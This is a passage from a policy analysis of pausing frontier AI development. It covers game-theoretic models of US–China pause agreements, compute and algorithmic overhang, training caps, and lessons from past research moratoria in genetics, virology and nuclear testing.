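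The middle row is the most relevant to whether countries would use a pause to develop oversight. A duty to do safety research helps hold the agreement together by making restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting. This benefit remains as long as verification raises the cost of monitoring by no more than about 27 percent.

The dates are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start. The 18.9 months falls to 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its own programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Gan drew on a range of four to eight months for the leader's advantage. At four months, if copying speed is unchanged, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of under six months, which is too short for an agreement to begin.

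Deterrence also does not guarantee that cheating would fail. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that feared being overtaken might want much better odds.

The payoffs also use a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, while the simulation produces 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

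The direction of the result is more convincing than any date. If chips keep accumulating, each country has less and less time to respond to cheating, even though neither appears to be gaining on the other. This is a serious problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–Chinese agreement, which includes a five-year pause.

### Whether countries would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* approaches the question without any compute or calendar. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control on the same scale, so a C of 2 means a loss twice as large as the prize. Racing brings speed and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while pausing removes the risk completely. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

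C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1

where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, σ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and p is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states with σ at 0.1, both race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it does not, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty lowers the thresholds. The paper's central claim, that a pause can serve a country's own interests, therefore holds for governments that fear losing control enough. Its evidence that governments increasingly fear this is expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes, which show growing concern but not how a government would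 weigh that concern against winning.

An unequal contest makes agreement harder, because the state that is behind expects to lose even if both pause. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning, the follower will match a pause only when C is at least 2.8, compared with 1.6 between equals. Similarly, in Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9 if the leader could expect 55 percent of the control after a race rather than half. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A joint pause that freezes China six months behind would keep it in second place for as long as the pause lasted.

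*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that pausing removes all risk, so it leaves out how the time is used. If a pause only cut the risk from 15 percent to 10, the threshold between equals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.5 with the same payoffs. This agrees with Gan's result on matched safety research, in which a pause that achieves little is also harder to agree on. The two models come from separate groups, but neither is neutral evidence. Gan's inputs come from forecasters who favour slowing AI down, and two of the seven people who wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

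### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Some people think the United States has more room than its lead of a few months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks what it would cost in the competition with China. Parrack argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute:

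- A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same rule, it could match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its compute and spend the rest on safety, security and customers.
- Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, in the economy or in its armed forces.
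- Slowing down may cost less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already cost OpenAI weeks to months.
- Extra time would help US companies to protect their models. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it overnight.

The last point fits Gan's model, where halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. The compute advantage is less secure. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts it at about seven to one, and the US lead at six to nine months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one company. When the leading US training runs used about 100,000 chips, China had enough to match them. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends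 continue, which would make it harder for China to match US training runs.

Parrack's argument is a stronger case for pacing than for a full stop, because a company that has stopped capability research gets no speed from its extra chips until it restarts. The argument also doesn't show that the company would use the spare compute for safety.

Parrack's figures also weaken Gan's case for a long agreement. If a US company researches 1.9 times as fast as its rival, the rival works at about 0.53 of the company's speed. In Gan's model, the follower reaches only 0.13 of the leader's speed by its own efforts, a value fitted to the assumed lead and catch-up time rather than calculated from chip counts. When Gan tests stronger followers, cooperation lasts only until month 2.5 with a follower at 0.42 and never starts with one at 0.71. A rival at 0.53 falls between these, so an agreement on the original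 terms would last less than three months, if it began at all. Cheaper monitoring would then matter most. At half the cost, an agreement needs a starting catch-up time of at least about 3.5 months, and even a follower with as much compute as the leader would take 4.4 months to catch up.

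## Compute and algorithms that build up during a pause

A pause stops developers from training more capable models, but chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas. Critics argue that this stored progress, the overhang, could make the end of a pause more dangerous than steady development would have been. Their argument has four steps:

1. During the pause, companies receive more and better chips, and researchers find ways to get more out of each one.
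2. The pause ends, and developers can use all of this at once.
3. The next models are far more capable than the last ones, with nothing in between.
4. Developers built and tested their oversight on the old models, and now have to rely on it for systems far beyond them.

The fourth step is the one that matters for oversight, because a jump in capability suddenly widens the gap between overseer and system. In Engels and colleagues' games, the success of oversight depended on that gap. A jump also removes the intermediate models in which researchers might have seen an oversight method start to fail.

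The objection was common in 2023. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarised a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. Alexander reasoned that a six-month pause might slow algorithmic progress slightly but would not slow hardware at all, so it would replace gradual progress with sudden progress. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, also expected a jump for a political reason. She argued that pressure to lift the pause would mount as countries outside the agreement caught up, and that governments would find it hard to lift it gradually.

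Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, gave a different version in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). He thinks the world is lucky to have "little to no 'compute overhang'" now. Researchers made the main breakthroughs about as early as the available chips allowed, so each further advance requires more hardware. This keeps progress gradual and confines it to large companies that governments can watch. In a reply to the critical essay *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht predicted that the investment behind today's AI would not survive a pause, and that others would then look for routes to advanced AI that depend less on a complicated international chip supply chain.

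Belrose and Leicht cannot both be right about the same pause. If investment collapses, chips stop accumulating, and today's companies have less compute for a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. Leicht fears new developers whom nobody is watching, and better oversight at existing companies would do little to address that risk.

### How much a year could store

Hardware overhang consists of chips that developers could have used for larger training runs, and algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that they have found but not yet used at full scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. A method that halves that requirement helps a developer as much as doubling its chips would, so the two overhangs multiply.

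Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. After a one-year pause, a training run could then use up to 4 × 6 = 24 times as much effective compute as the largest run before it. Without the pause, the company might have made the same increase in three steps of about 2.9 times each, four months apart, and tested its oversight at every step.

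The figure of 24 is an upper limit for these growth rates, because it assumes that the pause slows nothing except the training of better models. Other assumptions give much smaller results:

| During the one-year pause | Compute | Algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue at full speed | 4 times | 6 times | 24 times |
| Chip production slows, so compute only doubles | 2 times | 6 times | 12 times |
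| Algorithmic research gets a tenth of its usual compute | 4 times | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| Chip production and research both slow in these ways | 2 times | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| Algorithmic research stops completely | 4 times | No gain | 4 times |

The 1.8 comes from a rough rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Parrack's figures roughly fit this rule, since 3.5 times the compute made research 1.9 times as fast. With a tenth of the compute, research would run at about a third of its usual speed. A year would then bring about four months of normal progress, which at the sixfold yearly rate is a gain of about 1.8 times.

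The growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, slightly more than the fourfold in the example. It also says that developers could sustain that rate for a year or two after growth in their total chip supply began to slow, by using a larger share of their chips for training. Slower chip production would therefore take time to reduce the overhang.

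Most estimates of algorithmic progress are lower than sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them: about 2.8 times a year, based on the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months; about four times, which was Amodei's guess in 2025; and about three times, based on falling prices. At three times a year, the example's total would be 12 instead of 24.

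But these estimates predate a sharp acceleration in pretraining progress. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on its own code, where a lower figure means better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. The graph shows results by release date, so it cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. A member of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes a very large part of the speed-up in AI research to more efficient use of compute. If that is correct, the sixfold estimate is probably too low for a pause that began now.

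### Why a cap on training compute does not stop progress

If a pause at the start of 2026 had only banned training runs above 10^26 computing operations, Anthropic could still have built most of the Claude models it released that year. It trained most of them with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of capability growth in recent years.

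If methods improve sixfold a year, a run at the cap will match a run of 6 × 10^26 operations using today's methods after one year, and one of 3.6 × 10^27 after two. Lowering the cap each year could offset this, but a regulator would have to know how fast methods were improving. Outsiders have trouble estimating even how much compute a model took. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

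Under a compute cap, developers use better algorithms immediately in the models they may still train, so only the chips they may not use for larger runs build up. Under a capability cap, both chips and algorithmic improvements build up, because developers have to stop at the limit whether they reach it through more compute or better algorithms.

The perplexity limits that Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) are a cap of the second kind, at least for pretraining. A model that predicts text better than the limit allows would break it whether the improvement came from chips or from ideas. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Kaplan warns that a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more of it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training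 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would be good but less good than other ways of pacing. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit.

Any cap also becomes harder to enforce as the overhang grows. If a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips to train today, sixfold yearly gains would bring that down to about 280 chips in two years. More companies and countries could then build it, and a data centre of that size is much easier to hide. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* adds that the temptation to break the limit also grows, because whoever breaks it first would get a larger jump. Alexander extends the trend to the point where people could train frontier models on laptops, and a government would have to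 restrict ordinary computers or give up the cap.

### How much algorithmic research depends on compute

A pause could stop algorithms from accumulating if researchers needed very large experiments to find new ones, and they do need some. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Epoch AI expects that slower growth in compute would make new algorithmic improvements harder to find. Some methods also work only on large models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* gives the example of training models to reason, which would have failed on a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, no matter how many experiments researchers ran.

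The same essay, however, cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of one company's research and development compute in one year, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. A ban on large runs could leave most of that other compute untouched, which is why the essay relies mainly on its cap on research compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) formally models how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so algorithmic progress does not make up for the slower growth in compute. As a test, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and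 Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute in much the same way in both families, even though they used different algorithms.

That test supports the claim that bigger training runs give longer time horizons. It gives little evidence about whether researchers with fewer chips would have fewer good ideas, which determines the size of an algorithmic overhang. This is hard to settle from historical data because compute and algorithms improved together throughout the years the model draws on. AI agents now also do a growing share of the research. They need compute to run, but existing agents could still work on algorithms during a pause on training unless the pause restricted that use too.

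The square-root rule is a reasonable middle position. Under it, a pause that removed only the 10 percent of compute used for final training runs would slow algorithmic research by about 5 percent, and the year's gain would still be nearly 5.5 times. Cutting research compute by nine tenths would have a real effect, but it would also affect safety researchers unless the rules exempted them, and it is difficult to tell the two kinds of research apart.

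### Whether developers would catch up after a pause

Progress that builds up during a pause does harm only if developers can use it quickly. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) writes that developers might catch up to where they would have been without the pause, or they might resume at the old rate from where they stopped. He expects the result to fall between these but does not know where.

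The difference can decide whether a pause gains any time. The table covers the one-year pause with 24-fold annual growth, if developers need three months after the pause to train their first new model. It shows when they would reach two levels of capability at which today's oversight might fail, counted in months from the start of the pause.

| Level at which oversight fails | No pause | Pause, then full catch-up | Pause, then the old rate |
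|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's largest run | Month 9 | Month 15 | Month 21 |
| 576 times today's largest run | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 36 |

If the danger is close, even a complete catch-up leaves researchers about six more months, because the jump comes later than the danger would have come without a pause. If the danger is two years away, a complete catch-up cancels the whole delay. Researchers then lose a year of working with intermediate models and gain only whatever they learned from the old ones. Gan's simulation, in which only chips accumulated and a year's pause gained about five months, falls between these two cases.

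*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in 2023, gives reasons to expect that AI progress would only partly catch up after a pause. A pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into better AI, including chip research, chip factories, software tools and new graduates. If one of these kept growing while the others slowed, the slower ones would limit progress after the pause. Much of the work also has to happen in order, so using up an overhang might take nearly as long as making the same progress without a pause.

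How far demand for chips falls depends on how long people expect the pause to last. If selling far more tokens would bring in little extra revenue, as Gan's price figures suggest, companies in a long pause would have little reason to keep doubling their chips. But a company that expected to restart in six months would take delivery of everything it had ordered. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* predicts that a six-month pause would produce a full six months of overhang, but that five years of limits would slow hardware progress, because chipmakers improve by producing at scale. The essay also notes that a chip shortage, which the industry already has, leaves less room for a surplus.

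Automated research complicates both sides of the argument. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that compute overhang matters little because taking people out of AI research will speed it up far more. If so, progress would not be gradual even without a pause, which weakens the critics' objection that a pause would lead to a sudden jump. But automated researchers could also use up an overhang faster than people could, by preparing hundreds of improvements during the pause and combining them as soon as it ended. The bottlenecks that the 2023 essay relied on would then give less protection, except for physical ones such as chips and electricity.

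### Overhang in other technologies

If overhang were common, other technologies should show it. Jeffrey Heninger looked into this for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, he examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for steady growth, then a halt imposed from outside while the technology's main input kept improving, and then a burst back to the old trend.

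He found one near match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept improving engines and produced jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the pre-war trend.

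Other cases look similar but have different causes. Progress in optical cables halted and then caught up fully, because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, would be a good test because manufacturing improved during the ban. Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

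Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. He suggests that governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, investors and talented people leave a field after a ban, and the inputs to AI improve more slowly without their main customer.

The survey is good evidence that catch-up is not automatic, but weaker evidence about AI than several hundred graphs might suggest. Very few of the technologies were halted from outside while their inputs kept improving, so overhang had few chances to appear. A reader also commented at AI Impacts that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. The explanation about investors is also weaker now that AI companies have paying customers who would keep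 them in business. And the tendency of bans to become permanent would not reassure anyone who wants development to resume once oversight is ready.

Stored inputs can speed up a technology when nobody has banned it. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because many homes and offices already had computers, and many of those computers already had modems.

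### Holding the pause longer, or ending it in steps

The simplest reply to the objection is to keep the pause in place until it has served its purpose. If researchers have by then learned to supervise much stronger models, a jump in capabilities after the pause would do less harm. But their methods would have to work on all the models the overhang made possible, which they could not have tested. A long pause also needs limits on the inputs to AI development. If compute did keep doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in the five years that *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes to pause. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang, or require ever harsher international pressure to sustain.

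Another remedy is to release the accumulated progress slowly. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, described an ideal pause that would cover new chips and major algorithmic advances as well as larger models. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume at the new level. Oversight methods would then need to work only up to the next level.

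Raising the limit in such steps can leave the overhang growing. Suppose that after the one-year pause, regulators let developers increase the effective size of their training runs, counting chips and algorithms together, threefold every six months, or 9 times a year. If chips and algorithms again improve by 24 times a year, the overhang grows by about 2.7 times a year, and the limit becomes harder to enforce with every step. To use up the overhang, regulators would have to allow faster growth than before the pause. Even with threefold steps every three months, this would take about two and a half years.

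Steps work much better if the pause has also slowed growth in the inputs. In the fourth row of the first table, chips and algorithms together grow 3.5-fold a year. If this rate continued after the pause, threefold steps every six months would use up a year's overhang in about 16 months. Limits on chip production and research compute therefore help make a gradual restart possible, and regulators would have to keep them in place after the pause ended.

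Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy reaches a similar result by holding a company to its original path of development and giving the leftover compute to safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* favors avoiding a complete stop by using caps that rise slowly through the range of capabilities where preparation is most useful. Developers would then use some of the new compute and algorithms as they arrive, so less would build up. The essay allows that a complete pause could be right in some cases, such as when danger rises suddenly with capability or comes without early warning.

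### Which pauses the objection defeats

The objection is strongest against the kind of pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. That pause would have stopped only the largest training runs for a short, fixed period, well before models were dangerous, and let work on chips and research continue. Developers would have known roughly when they could restart and could have prepared. Such a pause could leave oversight worse off if developers caught up almost completely afterward, although researchers would still have kept any theory they had worked out during it.

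A cap on training compute alone fails because capabilities keep rising under it, but it can still be one part of an effort to slow AI development.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to very short delays, because little compute or algorithmic progress can build up during them. At a growth rate of 24-fold a year, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would allow a buildup of about 1.4-fold, less than a single ordinary step. But such a short delay also adds little time for research.

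The objection also fails against a pause that begins close to the dangerous level, since the danger would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. But supporters of such a pause have to judge correctly how close that level is. The objection does not defeat a longer pause that restricts chip production and research compute and then ends in steps, either. Such an agreement would be much harder to negotiate and inspect than a ban on large training runs, so governments would probably settle for the ban. Belrose and Leicht both base their arguments on the kind of pause that politics would probably produce, and they have the better case on that point. This is a reason to insist, before a pause begins, on a gradual restart and limits on chip production and research compute, while a government that wants the pause can still make them conditions of joining.

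## What earlier research moratoria produced

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous research before, in genetics, virology and nuclear weapons. The most productive halt was one of the shortest. These cases are evidence of how people use a pause, which formal models have to assume.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

By 1973, biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some feared creating a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses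 to DNA that could copy itself.

The eleven signatories asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee in the meantime to have the hazards tested, develop ways to contain them and write guidelines. They also proposed an international meeting for early 1975. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

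About 150 scientists met that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the effort, chose the guests himself and asked three working groups to bring draft recommendations. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about legal liability and predicted that government would step in, which made them more determined to finish the recommendations themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg had until noon to get the participants to agree to it. They voted overwhelmingly that "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the full statement, one because he had not seen its final wording. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

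The meeting also advanced the idea of weakening organisms so that they would die if they escaped the laboratory. Until then, scientists had mostly thought about keeping them inside. The biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on the method, and by the next morning one group had designed a safer virus on paper. The guidelines that NIH issued in 1976 required both physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Biological containment had three, and the second required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside.

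These protections had a fixed cost and a running cost. Somebody had to breed the weakened bacteria only once, but a researcher whose experiment needed a high-containment laboratory had to keep paying for one, and such laboratories were scarce. Researchers accepted the expense partly because NIH funded the vast majority of this work and could withhold its money. Other federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. NIH has revised the guidelines many times but did not propose a new policy to replace them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

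No other research pause has such a good record of getting oversight adopted. It is a weaker guide to safety, because the danger turned out to be small. Scientists at a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a dangerous germ, and from January 1979 NIH eased the rules for experiments with it. So nobody knows how well the containment would have worked against a serious threat. The rules also became less burdensome as the fear receded, whereas overseeing AI may become more burdensome as models become more capable.

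The pause on recombinant DNA research produced rules and designs but little knowledge of the hazards. Fredrickson, who became NIH director soon after Asilomar and oversaw the guidelines, writes that the answers would eventually have to come from the forbidden experiments. Most of them came after work resumed. A long AI pause would also produce little knowledge of the hazards.

Asilomar also left the public out. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter calling for public participation in the decision, but participants at the meeting did not formally discuss it. About five years of hearings, lawsuits and local disputes followed.

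### Three pauses in virus research

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012, at first for 60 days, to allow time for public discussion and for governments to review their rules. They ended the pause a year later. About a month after that, on February 21, 2013, the US government published two policy documents, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Scientists with US funding had to wait for the new rules before restarting.

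In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research, here meaning work that could make certain viruses more deadly or more transmissible. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that officials also asked scientists already doing such work on influenza, SARS and MERS to stop until a risk assessment was complete. Nature reported that two advisory bodies expected to finish it within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017. It produced the risk assessment and a framework under which the US health department reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding them.

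In 2024 the White House announced a broader successor to that framework, which would send more studies to special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Research institutions had prepared for the policy to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the new policy was complete.

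The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to write the policy. Reason (2025) reported later that month that NIH still appeared to be funding some risky virus research. The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on July 20, 2026, 321 days late.

Even then the suspension continued, and it will end only when agencies have published detailed guidance and set up an independent review body. The policy gives 180 days for the guidance in one passage and 120 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was planned for mid-November. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that 40 projects NIH had halted the year before, about half of them on tuberculosis, were still on hold in September.

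ASM, a society of microbiologists, wrote that the stop-work orders covered standard tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better tuberculosis treatment, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis awards. The order gave the scientists no safety work to do while officials decided which experiments were dangerous, so the pause was largely idle time for them.

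The policy has stronger enforcement than the 1976 guidelines did. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the new review body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. But the policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and provides no way to do them safely, so part of a temporary suspension has become permanent. It also won't cover most privately funded research until Congress acts. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy either too loosely or too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

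These three pauses produced rules about which experiments researchers may do and who decides. They are some evidence that a pause can lead to better supervision of researchers, but much weaker evidence that it leads to new safety techniques. The government also replaced its framework twice within nine years, so institutions that invested in complying with one set of rules could not count on those rules lasting.

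### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each country publicly declared its own halt, and they signed no treaty. The talks depended on finding a way to check compliance, which was difficult because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments. The US government greatly increased its funding for detection research through a programme called Vela.

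The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on September 1, 1961, when it began a series of dozens of tests that it had prepared while the talks went on. One of them was of the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960.

In 1963 the three original governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests without entering another's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for more than 25 years. The moratorium deserves only part of the credit for the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public anger about radioactive fallout also pushed governments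 to agree.

The nuclear test moratorium is the only one of these pauses that bound rival powers, so it is the closest parallel to an agreement between the United States and China. The Soviet tests that ended it also resemble the overhang that critics of an AI pause fear, since weapons designers kept working during the halt and used their results as soon as it ended. The most relevant product of the period was detection research, which could continue after the moratorium collapsed because its sponsor wanted the results whether or not the talks succeeded.

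### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

AI has had one recent stoppage with a clear beginning and end, though it was not coordinated and did not stop research. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, or giving any foreign person access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

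The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said the letter did not specify the national security concern behind it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) described a general fear in Washington that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

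In late June, officials let Anthropic supply some trusted partners. They lifted the controls on June 30, and the company restored access the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to added safeguards. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

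Anthropic could still train new models, although some projects may have slowed when foreign employees lost access. The episode is good evidence that a government can take a leading model off the market within a day, and that the company will then work quickly to get it back. Outsiders can learn little about oversight from the episode, because they don't know what test Anthropic had to pass or what it changed.

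### What separated productive pauses from idle ones

| Pause | What stopped | Task for the time | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Test explosions | A permanent, verifiable ban | Research on detection; a partial treaty two years later | Soviet tests |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two types of experiment | Assess hazards, write guidelines, hold a meeting | Interim rules after seven months, full guidelines after 23 | A vote at the planned meeting |
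| H5N1, 2012–2013 | Work on making the virus more transmissible | Public discussion and government rules | US rules a month afterwards | The researchers' decision |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–2017 | Federal funding for some virus research | A risk assessment | The assessment and a review framework | Adoption of the framework |
| Gain-of-function, from 2025 | Federal funding for a wider range of research | A new policy within 120 days | The policy after 441 days | Guidance and a review body must come first |
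| Anthropic, June 2026 | Access to two models | Not public | Safeguards, not described in public | The government lifted its controls |

The halt on recombinant DNA research had four advantages. The community was small, its main funder could enforce the rules, the letter named specific tasks, and the meeting set a deadline. The 2025 suspension also had a funder with leverage, a named task and a deadline, yet the policy took more than three times as long as the order allowed. Those three conditions are therefore not enough to ensure that a policy is finished on time.

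One likely reason is that the people who wrote the rules were not always the ones held up by the delay. At Asilomar, scientists who wanted to resume their own experiments had to write the statement that would let them do so. In 2025, officials wrote the policy while tuberculosis researchers lost research time. Officials also wrote the policy while researchers waited in the 2014 pause, and that pause too ran far past its expected length. Anthropic, which was losing sales, had its models back in under three weeks. This explanation fits the American cases fairly well, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

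The sample is also biased. People remember Asilomar because scientists observed the halt and the feared disaster never came, and some of its best-known histories were written by participants or by officials who later ran the system. Calls for a pause that nobody followed, such as the 2023 AI letter, seldom appear in lists of moratoria. Even Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), who argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that scientists can regulate themselves, concede that more recent events seem to suggest otherwise. They base their case on the history of the first recombinant DNA guidelines, but one well-remembered success cannot show how often pauses succeed.

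### How far AI shares these conditions

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI pause would require agreement among a smaller group than the biologists' moratorium did. The heads of the largest US labs publicly agreed on pacing within hours. But an AI company that paused could lose customers worth billions of dollars, whereas a biologist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery. An agreement that included China would also have to bind a rival government, which no scientific meeting could do.

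AI has no equivalent of NIH. Its leading developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot control them by withholding grants. In virus research, rules tied to federal funding do not cover most private work. Similar rules in AI would miss nearly all frontier development. Governments would need legal powers instead, and the June order suggests that the United States can find some, at least against its own companies.

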